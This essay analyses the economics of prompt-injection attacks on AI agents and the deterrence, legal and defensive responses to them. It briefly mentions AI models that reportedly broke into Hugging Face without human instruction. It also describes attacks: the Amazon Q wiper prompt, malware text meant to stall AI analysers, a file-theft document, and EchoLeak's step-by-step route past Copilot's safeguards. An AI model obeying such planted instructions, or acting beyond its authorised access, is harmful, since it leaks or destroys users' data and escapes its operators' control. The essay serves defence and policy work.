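A developer who installs a malicious tool brings the attacker's text directly to an agent. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the security company Ox Security reviewed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. These included ordinary software packages, agent skills and MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol standard.

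Ox found injected instructions, including instructions hidden in tool descriptions, in 22 percent of the MCP servers and 26 percent of the skills it had flagged as suspicious. It found code that runs automatically when someone installs or loads the component in 16 percent of the flagged servers and none of the flagged skills.

These shares cover only components that already looked suspicious, so they do not show how common injection is overall. Island, another security company, estimates that about 3.3 percent of all MCP server builds show some sign of manipulating the agent or its output, though such a sign does not necessarily mean an attack.

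Estimates of the share of unsafe skills vary widely with the definition of unsafe. Snyk, which sells security software, found at least one security flaw in 36.8 percent of nearly 4,000 skills, but that includes honest mistakes such as careless handling of passwords. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined a registry of 25,187 skills, where 814 looked suspicious and 21 proved malicious. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned about 150,000 skills and flagged 620. Manual review confirmed 400 of those as malicious, or about 0.3 percent of all the skills scanned.

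Even by the lower figures, data theft is far more common in skills than on the open web. Of the 400 malicious skills, 89.8 percent included data theft, or about one in 420 of all the skills surveyed. Khodayari and colleagues searched more than a billion web pages and found injections for stealing data on only ten. Web page readers are mostly people and simple crawlers, but everyone who loads a skill has an agent, often with access to files and passwords. The share *q* of targets worth hijacking is therefore much higher for skills.

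Attackers who target agents do not necessarily rely on prompt injection, because those who can get their own code to run don't need it. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) sorted 82 hidden malicious skills by their main goal, which was installing malicious software for 34 of them and prompt injection for only two.

The contrast with Ox's 26 percent may come partly from different definitions. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) counts any hidden or deceptive instruction outside a skill's stated purpose as prompt injection. A skill that secretly tells the agent to upload a password file is therefore an injection, though it would count as theft if attacks were classified by goal.

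MCP servers also give attackers an advantage that skills do not. Ox found that 67 percent ran on the publisher's own machines, where nobody else can verify the code. A publisher could pass a review and add the injection afterwards with no extra effort.

### Why the observed attacks are crude

Attackers have made little use of the better injections that researchers have already published. Defenses may deter attackers, since many agents run on models that resist most injections, but that does not explain why these better injections are so little used. Some current models remain easy to hijack, and four of 26 obeyed even the $3 page. If resistance were the main obstacle, attackers would have good reason to tailor stronger injections to the weaker models.

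Alternatively, agents on the open web may not be worth attacking yet. Probably few of them can spend money without approval, and deceiving people still works. Criminals ignored industrial controllers for years for similar reasons, even though the controllers had almost no protection. The data theft in skill registries supports this explanation, because it shows that criminals attack agents that have something to steal. So does the case of the scam advertiser, who put the most work into his injections and had an established way to profit from them.

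The web surveys may also have missed the serious attacks. None covered private email, calendars or company documents, where an attacker would plant an injection aimed at one executive. A site can also show an injection only to visitors that look like AI agents and give Common Crawl a clean page, which is one reason Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound. These gaps could easily hide targeted attacks, but they are less likely to hide mass fraud, which needs many exposures and would probably lead some victims to complain.

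The best-supported explanation for the low number of mass-fraud attacks is that agents are not yet worth attacking. If so, the low number is poor evidence that current defenses work, because attacks could increase as agents gain access to money, even if models become no easier to hijack. For targeted attacks, the surveys provide almost no evidence either way.

Better data could separate the explanations:

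- Agent companies could publish how many agents can pay without approval. If malicious injections increase along with that number while success rates stay the same or fall, the value of the targets is probably driving the attacks.
- Researchers could browse with decoy agents that look like popular products, and compare the pages they receive with those in Common Crawl. Injections that only the decoys receive would show that attackers are hiding them from surveys.
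- If one company makes its agent much more resistant, researchers could check whether injections written for that agent become less common than those written for competitors. A drop would be evidence of deterrence.
- Email providers and agent companies could report how many injections they block in private messages and documents, and how many get through.
- Payment companies could report disputed payments that an agent had made. Stripe's records for the account behind the $3 fee might show whether anyone ever paid it by card.

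## Cases of targeted, state and politically motivated attackers

The web surveys miss private messages, so the evidence on targeted attackers has to come from individual cases. Few of these are public, and most of what is known about them comes from security companies.

Higher costs do less to deter an attacker who can keep retrying against one valuable victim, or a state agency that doesn't have to earn its money back. Someone who wants damage or publicity may be satisfied with an attack that earns nothing, or even one that fails.

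### From amateurs to intelligence services

In the comic essay *This World of Ours* (2014), James Mickens, then a researcher at Microsoft, complained that his colleagues invent elaborate attackers and neglect ordinary needs such as memorable passwords. In reality, he wrote, "you're either dealing with Mossad or not-Mossad", referring to the Israeli intelligence service. He argued that a good password and some caution about strange emails will probably be enough against not-Mossad, but that nothing will be enough against Mossad. His joking suggestions for that case include magical amulets and moving into a submarine.

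If no affordable defense stops a top intelligence service, researchers should work on the attackers whom ordinary precautions do stop. That supports judging an imperfect defense against prompt injection by its effect on fraudsters. But these two categories leave out the many attackers who have more patience than a spammer and much less money than a state.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the American research organization RAND on preventing the theft of trained models, provides a finer scale. It sorts operations into five classes by the people, time and money behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reuses these classes for the research behind the models.

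| Class of operation | People and time | Budget up to | Injection searches the budget would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 | None |
| Professional opportunist | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | 7 |
| Crime syndicate | Ten people, several months | $1 million | about 770 |
| Standard operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, a year | $10 million | about 7,700 |
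| Top-priority operation by a leading state agency | 1,000 people, years | $1 billion | about 770,000 |

The last column, which is not from RAND, shows each budget divided by $1,300, the rough computing cost of one working injection against Chen and colleagues' hardened model, including failed searches. That cost excludes labor, so the column shows only the likely scale.

If a better defense raised the cost of each search another sixfold, the opportunist could afford just one, while the standard state operation could still afford almost 1,300. A defense would have to multiply the $1,300 cost nearly 8,000 times before a single injection used up that operation's whole budget. Hardening a model can make attacks too expensive for the attackers with the least money, but nothing in the published experiments comes close to doing so for those with the most.

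RAND warns that even a correct estimate of an attack's total cost can mislead defenders who face state attackers. States have already paid for staff, infrastructure and tools, and they reuse the tools, so the next attack costs them much less than it would cost someone starting from nothing.

However, the classes describe operations, and a state can also run cheap ones. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. Most people who interest a foreign government would therefore face a much weaker attack than Mickens's Mossad would mount. Nevo and colleagues also left out injections that don't lead to code execution, because these are less likely to help anyone steal a model. Their scale shows what attackers can spend but doesn't measure how well they would do at prompt injection.

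### The wiping prompt in Amazon Q

In July 2025 a hacker planted a prompt in the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant. According to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the hacker instructed the agent to return the user's computer to a near-factory state and to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon then distributed the prompt to users in an official release.

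Getting in seems to have taken almost no effort. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), the hacker claims to have proposed a code change on July 13 and then received "admin credentials on a silver platter". PC Gamer adds the claim that the proposal came from a random account with no existing access. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the breach to an access token with broader permissions than it should have had. The hacker used the token to add code that went automatically into the July 17 release. Fortune (2025) reports that users could download this version for two days.

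Amazon said that no customer lost anything because a syntax error kept the malicious code from running. The hacker told reporters that the wiper was "designed to be defective" and was meant to expose Amazon's "AI security theater". The error is consistent with that account, but it could also have been accidental. The stated motive comes only from the hacker, whom the coverage does not name and who had reason to sound harmless.

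The method also fits an attacker who wanted publicity. Someone who can add code to an official release can delete files more reliably with ordinary code than by prompting a language model, but a prompt makes a better story about AI.

If the stated motive is true, this attacker succeeded with an attack success rate of zero, because the reward was news coverage, which came whether or not any agent followed the prompt. Training the model to resist injections would have lowered *p* without depriving the hacker of anything. Amazon's silence may even have helped the hacker, who claimed to be testing whether the company would "publicly own up". Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon apparently removed the prompt on July 18, but Amazon published its bulletin only on July 23, the day of 404 Media's report.

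### State malware with messages for AI analysts

Security companies increasingly use language models to examine suspicious files, which gives malware developers a reason to include text aimed at those models. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a Mac implant that steals browser data, command histories and stored passwords. Its code also contains 38 fake system messages about expired tokens, full disks and repeated failures. The messages imitate the format an analysis tool might use to pass instructions to its model. A model that treated them as genuine might cut its analysis short or refuse to continue.

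This injection targets the defender's agent instead of the victim's. Nobody outside the operation knows how much work it took, but the messages total only 3.5 kilobytes of text, and the rest of the implant probably took far more. SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, does not name a victim or report that the messages fooled any analysis tool.

SentinelLABS has "high confidence" that the implant belongs to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. Apple's malware scanner detects the implant with a rule from a family that SentinelLABS associates with the country, and a related sample also triggers a rule from another such family. But the first rule matches the implant's exact fingerprint, so the link depends partly on Apple's reasons for grouping the implant with that family. The evidence that the implant is related to other programs is stronger than the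 evidence of who used it.

The security company ESET found a simpler version in a script that a Russia-aligned group, UAC-0099, used in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script contained a comment asking for help with building a nuclear weapon. The comment has no effect when the script runs, but ESET believes it was meant to make an AI scanner refuse to read further before reaching the malicious part. ESET calls the trick GuardBreaker.

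This attribution has a more specific basis, because the script installs a program that, according to ESET, only this group uses. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* reports that the group has previously passed targets to Sandworm, a hacking unit linked to Russian military intelligence. The injection took one line of text, and ESET does not report that it worked.

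Injections like these benefit attackers by delaying detection. As with Schechter and Smith's serial thief, halving the chance of exposure doubles the value of an attack. A free comment is therefore worth adding even if it works on very few scanners. Criminals had reached the same conclusion earlier, and SentinelLABS lists several criminal packages that carried a single block of text meant to stop AI tools from analyzing them.

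### Stealing files from a chosen victim

The reported case most like the attack on an executive's mailbox comes from F6, a Russian security company. CNews' *Гибридный заход* (2026) reports that in October 2026 F6 found a Russian-language document disguised as a notification. It contained a command that any AI agent reading it should collect files with certain extensions from the device and put them in a particular folder. A text file with information about the collection would then go to the attackers' server.

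F6 has not said who received the document, what it cost to produce or whether any AI agent followed the injected instructions. It lists the activity among nine state-aligned groups that used AI against Russian companies in 2026, but also describes it as unattributed. The state link is F6's judgment, and the company sells protection against such groups. The case shows little more than that someone tried to use injection for theft in what looks like a spying operation.

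Researchers have demonstrated a working version. In early 2025, Aim Labs, a security research team, found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's email and files, by sending the user one email. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how the attack got past one safeguard after another:

1. The instructions read like an ordinary email, so Microsoft's injection detector did not block them.
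2. They made Copilot put the stolen data into a web address, written in a link format that the product's safeguards did not catch.
3. The address belonged to an image, which a browser loads automatically, so the user did not have to click.
4. The request went through a Microsoft Teams address that the browser's security policy allowed.

The subtitle of *EchoLeak* calls this a "real-world" exploit, meaning that it worked on a commercial product, not that anyone had used it against a real victim. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw.

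Aim Labs reported the exploit chain to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). For about four months, anyone else who had found the same chain could have tried it on a Copilot user of their choice by sending an email. Finding it required real expertise, though neither company has put a figure on the effort. That effort would be a serious fixed cost for a mass fraudster, but a crime syndicate with a $1 million budget could pay several specialists for months to find such a chain.

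Microsoft's statement makes wide use of EchoLeak unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against a few careful thefts. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. The known cases are also biased toward injections that are easy to find. Security companies share malware, examine it and publish what they see, but an injection in one minister's inbox may leave them nothing to examine.

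### Whether states economize

The main reason not to dismiss raising attacker cost as a defense against states is that intelligence services have limits too. They have a limited number of skilled people, prefer methods that take fewer resources, and lose tools and access when someone exposes an operation. Raising attacker cost could therefore change whom they attack and how.

Imagine a unit of ten people with 2,500 working days a year between them. The number of victims it can pursue is:

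victims per year = working days / days per victim

At 25 days per victim, the unit can pursue 100 people a year, and it will presumably start with the most valuable. If better defenses double the work per victim, it can pursue only 50, which spares the people ranked 51st to 100th but does not protect the executive ranked tenth.

A defense can also make the unit switch methods. Suppose the unit needs 10 days to read an official's email by injection and 30 days by stealing her password. A defense that makes injection take 400 days, 40 times as long, only triples the time needed, because the unit will steal the password instead. Hardening the agent further won't slow this attacker until stealing the password becomes harder too.

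There is good evidence that state groups look for savings. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers call the cost of premium models and computing one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI. The same researchers saw a Chinese espionage group combine commercial AI models with existing security-testing tools. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that another Chinese group ran its own model on cloud computers it had broken into during a campaign against American medical facilities.

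GuardBreaker and Gaslight follow this pattern. In both cases, groups with state links added prompt injections to conventional malware, which carried out the theft or break-in. The injections took them very little effort and resembled ones criminals had already tried. If every scanner ignored fake error messages and mentions of nuclear weapons, both groups would lose a small advantage but keep their main method.

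The evidence on how much attackers fear exposure is mixed. Gaslight's developers kept the credential for their control channel out of the program's logs, because a defender who recovered it might be able to read the operators' commands. But Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups are experimenting with open-source attack agents that "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch.

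Limited staff is becoming less of a constraint on attackers. CNews reports that a Chinese group attacked about 30 companies in 2025 and had Anthropic's Claude Code carry out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. If AI agents took over 80 percent of the work of the unit above, each victim would need 5 days of human labor instead of 25, and the unit could pursue 500 victims a year. If defenses then doubled the work per victim, the unit could still pursue 250, more than twice as many as it could before either change. This assumes that staff time is the only limit and that the unit can find 250 people worth spying on.

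In September 2026, Anthropic described a Russian hacking campaign. The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* reports that the group attacked more than 20 organizations, emptied email accounts at at least two makers of drone components, and used AI agents to process hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic considers the group consistent with Midnight Blizzard, which the United States and Britain have linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The security company TrendAI notes in LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies* that people were still directing the work.

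The known methods in that campaign were mostly phishing, stolen logins and intercepted internet traffic, not hijacking victims' AI agents. This could mean that prompt injection was too expensive or unreliable, but the group may simply have had other methods that already worked. It was certainly willing to put effort into targeting individuals. It broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, apparently to reach guests with ties to Ukraine, including officials and employees of drone makers.

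Full automation would further ease attackers' staffing limits. In October 2026, F6 said it had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks, partly because they took a lot of resources. In November, Google reported the first evidence of one. An exposed server held a system that compared software before and after a patch, identified the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it with no person involved. Notes on the server were in Russian and the apparent targets were French websites, which is not enough to tell whether the operator worked for a state.

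None of these cases shows a state abandoning a victim because an attack had become too expensive. That is weak evidence against deterrence, since nobody would publish such a decision. The cases do support the more modest claim that cost affects which methods states choose. It is unknown how much cost reduces the number of victims, and cheaper AI labor is increasing that number.

### Defenses that work without deterrence

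When an attacker can't be deterred, a defense has to make the attack fail or limit the damage. In its recommendations for stopping crime syndicates, insiders and more capable attackers, RAND assumes that the attacker has some access or knowledge the defender doesn't expect. Defenders therefore need to give outsiders as few ways in as possible. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who says that with a persistent attacker, "the attack surface is the vulnerability". Defenders also need to put at least two independent layers of security in front of anything valuable.

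For agents, this mostly means restricting what they can read and do. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, describes the attack as another case of the combination he warns about: private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. If software completely removes any one of the three, this kind of theft fails however much the attacker spends on wording. Copilot's browser policy still left a way to send data out.

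Amazon's case called for more conventional measures. A token with narrower permissions would have kept the hacker from adding code, and a person reviewing the release might have noticed the instruction to delete everything. Users with backups that the agent couldn't reach could have recovered even if the wiper had worked. Disclosing a fault quickly could reduce the reward for someone who wants to embarrass a company, because the attacker has less to expose once the company has admitted it.

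Companies that analyze malware need a rule for what happens when a model refuses or stops early. ESET recommends that no single model have the authority to declare code safe, and that a missing answer trigger further checks. Under that rule, the nuclear weapon comment would lead to more checks of the script instead of hiding it. SentinelLABS advises keeping hostile content out of the model entirely where necessary. Juraj Janosik, who leads ESET's work on AI, told Help Net Security that some additional layers that don't use AI may be cheaper and more reliable than complex models.

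Monitoring still matters against attackers who don't fear being caught, because the sooner someone notices a hijacked agent, the less it can steal. But it may not delay attackers for as long as it used to. In the Russian campaign, agents checked whether security software had begun to recognize the group's malware, and if so they rebuilt it until it went undetected again. A defender who only blocks known malware would soon face a new version. Revoking the stolen logins as well would force the group to find another way in.

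## Attribution and the threat of punishment

The threat of punishment is a cost to the attacker that the defender does not have to create. In the profit formula it is *sL*, the chance of punishment (*s*) times the attacker's loss if punished (*L*). The examples so far omit this term.

### Certainty and severity

The idea comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offense if he expects more from it than from using his time and resources in some other way. If the offense brings in *Y*, and *U* is the value he places on an amount of money, then:

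expected value = *s* × *U*(*Y* − *L*) + (1 − *s*) × *U*(*Y*)

For someone to whom every dollar matters equally, this is just *Y* − *sL*.

Take the campaign that makes a $150 profit from the $3 fee, and suppose that punishment would cost the attacker $100,000. Actual penalties can be about this large. *Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, reports that three men who wrote and used the Mirai malware each received five years' probation, 2,500 hours of community service and an order to pay $127,000.

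| Chance of punishment | Cost of the punishment | Expected penalty | Remaining profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 | $10 | $140 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | $100 | $50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100,000 | $100 | $50 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $1,000 | −$850 |

The second and third rows have the same expected penalty. Catching more offenders costs money, so in Becker's model, if offenders are indifferent to risk, a government should catch very few of them and punish those few very harshly. He thought this saving might explain why some countries had combined severe sentences with little policing.

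Research on actual offenders suggests the opposite. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarizes a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people far more than the punishment does. In *Deterrence*, Nagin later narrowed this to the certainty of apprehension, as opposed to the severity of whatever follows. The finding fits Becker's model only if offenders like risk, because such people are deterred more by a tenfold higher chance of losing than by a tenfold larger loss. Simpler explanations are possible. Someone with $5,000 cannot pay a $1 million fine, and someone who doesn't expect to be caught has no reason to look up the sentence.

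In the example, about a 1 in 670 chance of punishment would cancel the fraudster's profit. The attacker with a 17 percent chance of getting into a $1 million mailbox has an expected gain of about $170,000, so even if punishment were as bad for him as losing $1 million, the chance of it would have to be about one in six to cancel that gain. If he works for a foreign state, he may be beyond the reach of any court. Police are much more likely to investigate a break-in at an executive's mailbox than a hundred thefts of $3, so the fraudster, whom a small risk would deter, may face almost no risk of punishment.

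### Why injections are hard to trace

The owner of a shopping agent might notice the $3 charge six weeks later and report it. The agent may have read dozens of pages that day. If its logs contain only the conversation with the user, nobody can tell which page contained the order to pay. If the logs also list the pages' addresses, investigators can revisit the pages, but the attacker has had six weeks to remove the text. Only a saved copy of what the agent read would show for certain where the order came from, and a company may have good privacy reasons not to keep one.

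An ordinary intruder connects to the victim's computer, which may record where the connection came from. Someone who plants an injection doesn't have to be online when it takes effect. If the injection gets the agent to make a payment, the money comes from the owner's account, so the bank's records look much like those of a purchase the owner wanted.

The page may not belong to the attacker either. If he put the text in a product review, the shop carried it unknowingly and can tell investigators only which account posted the review. That account may have cost ten cents and been verified with a stranger's phone number. Users can also carry an attacker's text unknowingly when they forward an email or paste copied text into a chat. In the Amazon Q case, Amazon's own official release carried the text.

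Wording is a poor clue to authorship. Most injections on the web come from a small number of templates, so identical injections may come from different people who copied the same text. AI-generated code probably also reveals less about an attacker's habits than code the attacker wrote himself. SC Media reports that the payment code on Zscaler's $3 page explained every step in detailed comments, which is typical of AI-generated code.

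### What attackers leave behind

A thief has to tell the agent where to send the money or stolen files, which gives investigators a lead. A vandal who only wants files deleted doesn't have to name a destination. Vandals, whom higher costs deter least, are therefore also likely to be harder to identify.

The wallet and the Stripe account behind the $3 page are both leads. Anyone can see payments into and out of a cryptocurrency wallet, but not who owns it. The owner's name may become known when he sells the currency through an exchange that checks its customers' identities. Stripe also has to identify the people it pays, though a criminal may have given it someone else's details.

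The GitHub account that Zscaler linked to the page is a better lead. Other sites connected to it were set up to make agents pay to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses. The account doesn't identify the operator by itself, but it connects what looked like unrelated small thefts into one case that police might consider worth their time. Police could then ask GitHub and the companies hosting the ten sites for whatever email addresses, login records and billing details they have. One careless login or payment could be enough to identify the operator.

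Investigations of other criminal services have succeeded in this way. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a man who sold attacks on websites and used Cloudflare, which protects sites and hides where they are hosted. The investigation that led to his arrest in 2018 began with his Cloudflare service, which was linked to his Google account. In another case, the operators of Hansa, an illegal market, moved their server to Lithuania. Investigators found it through a payment from a Bitcoin address that appeared in the old server's logs.

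Agent companies could help identify attackers by keeping, for a limited time, the address and text of any page that an agent read shortly before it paid someone or sent out data. The companies could also use these records to find other victims. The records would be of little use against an attacker who uses stolen accounts throughout and never cashes out in his own name.

### Whether planting an injection is a crime

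The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). It prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access, and allows civil suits as well as prosecutions (Ohm, *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*).

The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court decided, six to three, that this did not exceed his authorized access. According to the law firm Proskauer's summary, a person exceeds authorized access only by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to him, such as particular files or folders, a test the Court compared to a gate that is either up or down.

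In *Ignore Prior Instructions*, Khanna, an undergraduate at Cornell, argues that a planted injection does not meet this test. The attacker writes on his own page, and the agent has permission to read that page and then uses permissions its owner gave it, so nobody goes through a closed gate. Khanna also argues that an agent cannot have the intent that the law requires. This argument seems weaker, because the person who planted the text clearly intended the result. Intent is a harder problem in the incidents that *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) discusses, such as the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which no human had directly instructed to do it.

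Kilovaty (2024), a law professor, takes the opposite view in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*. He argues that a prompt that gets past an AI system's restrictions can be unauthorized access, just as SQL injection is, even though the attacker only types into a box open to everyone. He acknowledges an objection based on legal scholar Orin Kerr's distinction between real barriers and speed bumps. A model that obeys a few injections in every hundred might count as a speed bump.

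His critics also find some support in *Van Buren*. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) calls it a stretch to treat such prompting as hacking, since it doesn't bypass a code restriction or involve a false password. But both works mainly concern users who talk an AI system into producing forbidden content. The case for calling it hacking is stronger when an injection makes an agent send out a stranger's documents, because the attacker gets files he could not have opened himself. Khanna and Kilovaty both rely on the analogy with SQL injection, and neither cites a prosecution for prompt injection.

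A recent ruling on AI agents could help either side. According to Ropes & Gray's *In Law360, Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means* (2026), the court held that, on the facts of the case, an agent that helps a user navigate a website does not access it without authorization, because the user is the one who accesses the site. If the same is true of a hijacked agent, its owner accessed his own mailbox, which he was entitled to do, and Khanna's gap remains. But a court could also reason that an agent acts for whoever directs it, which during a successful injection is the attacker. The ruling may not extend far in either direction, since Ropes & Gray think it could matter whether the user's device or the AI system itself communicates with the site.

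Another part of the CFAA, which doesn't depend on access, covers anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causes damage to a computer without authorization. This fits an injection that deletes files. Khanna questions whether ordinary language qualifies, but "information" is broad. His more serious doubt is about causation. The agent decides to delete the files after reading the injected text, so a defendant could argue that the agent's decision caused the damage.

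For the $3 fee, wire fraud is probably the better charge. This federal crime covers schemes to obtain money through false statements sent electronically across state or national borders, with a maximum sentence of 20 years in most cases. The license key was fake, so the demand for payment was false. Human visitors to Zscaler's page saw the same false offer as the software did, so a defendant would have a weak argument that he deceived only software.

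British law has fewer of these gaps. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to a person who makes a computer perform any function in order to access programs or data he knows he is not entitled to. This covers an attacker who makes an agent email him its owner's files, even if he never bypasses an access control himself. Another section covers unauthorized acts meant to impair a computer or its data. The Fraud Act 2006 addresses false fees, and a false statement can count under it even if the fraudster submits it to a system that responds without human involvement.

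In the European Union, a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalize intentional access without right, but only where the offender infringes a security measure. That condition could raise the same problem as the gate in *Van Buren*. The directive also covers deleting or altering data. A 2019 directive on payment fraud fits the $3 fee more closely because it covers causing a transfer of money for unlawful gain by introducing or transmitting computer data without right. It is less clear whether someone who publishes text on his own website "introduces" it into the agents that read it.

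Hiding text is not illegal in itself. Many of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were only meant to keep content out of AI systems. A site owner who asks agents to leave makes no false claim, takes nothing and damages nothing, so none of these offenses seems to apply. The owner may also have few alternatives. Ropes & Gray write that after *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the CFAA offers businesses limited protection against unwanted agents, which leaves them mostly with contract terms and technical safeguards. A hidden request is a crude technical safeguard. Luring agents to a page that never finishes loading is more doubtful, because the owner deliberately wastes someone else's computing. An instruction to delete the visitor's files would be hard to defend as a way of keeping visitors out.

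The law can also pressure the company that deploys an agent, which is much easier to find than the attacker. Khanna proposes that such companies should have a duty to take reasonable precautions. His precedent is a 2003 settlement between the US Federal Trade Commission and the clothing company Guess, which had failed to protect customers' data adequately from attacks such as SQL injection. But Guess could have used a known and complete fix for SQL injection. Because prompt injection has no such fix, a court would have to decide how imperfect a defense can be and still count as reasonable.

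### What police action did to attack-for-hire sites

The best measurements of how police action affects a criminal online service come from studies of booters. These websites sell denial-of-service attacks, which knock a victim offline by flooding it with traffic. A month's subscription typically cost $10 to $20, and many customers were young people who wanted to disrupt an opponent in an online game.

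In 2019, Collier and colleagues compared the number of attacks with the dates of police actions. They counted attacks using honeypots that booters unknowingly used to relay their traffic, and the running totals that booters publish as advertising. They used a statistical model to estimate how many attacks to expect each week from June 2016 to April 2019, given the rising trend and the seasons, then looked for periods when the actual number was significantly lower. They found five, each coinciding with a police action, a sentencing or the closure of a marketplace. The last column of the table multiplies the reduction by its duration.

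| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Equivalent weeks without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter section (2016) | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| FBI seizes 15 domains, with three arrests (2018) | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| Mirai sentencing and other events (2018) | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| Sentencing in the case of vDOS, a booter (2017) | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Seizure of Webstresser, the largest booter (2018) | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |

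Closing many sites, or the place where customers found them, reduced attacks more than removing the market leader did. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146 percent, apparently in revenge against the Dutch police.

The study had no control group. The researchers also started from the drops and then matched them to events, so some matches could be coincidences. The booters' own totals fell at the same times, which supports the results. The differences between countries are weaker support, because the paper reports in one passage a significant 33 percent drop in Russia after the FBI's action, and in another no significant drop. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), an independent study of the FBI's action, also found only a temporary reduction, and one booter soon continued under a new domain name.

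The cheapest measure was a set of Google ads that Britain's National Crime Agency bought for about six months from December 2017. They told people in the UK who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. British attacks had been growing steadily but levelled off, while American attacks grew faster than before. The ads cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues, but growth resumed after they stopped, and similar ads elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

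Police tried a much larger operation in December 2022, seizing 49 domains, and took another 13 the following May. They also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. Vu and colleagues, some of whom had monitored the booters for the police, found that over half of the sites in the first wave came back, typically within a day, and all the sites in the second wave came back, typically within two days. The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 percent for about six weeks at most, and the second had little effect. But the returning sites had 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors.

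Becker's calculation may explain little of these effects. Booter operators told researchers in 2014 that they were not worried about the police. Collier and colleagues doubt that the later actions worked by changing anyone's estimate of the risk. They think that the ads undermined a common belief among customers that booting was harmless and practically legal, and that the seizures made working sites harder to find.

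Taking away payment methods also reduced sales. When PayPal closed booters' accounts, only 11 percent of the vDOS customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. This is direct evidence for the payment bottleneck that Levchenko and colleagues had inferred for spam. However, vDOS probably stayed profitable until the police arrested its operators.

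For prompt injection, the closest equivalent to a booter is the seller of a $150-a-month injection tool. He also needs customers to find him, so seizing his site or closing the forum where he advertises could hurt his business for a while. Neither step would affect a fraudster who writes his own injections or disable tools already delivered.

Warnings might work better on pranksters, who resemble the booters' young customers and are not deterred by a low success rate. British police could simply tell those customers that buying an attack was a crime, but a similar warning about hidden text would have to explain that a false demand for $3 is probably fraud, while a request that AI systems go away is probably legal.
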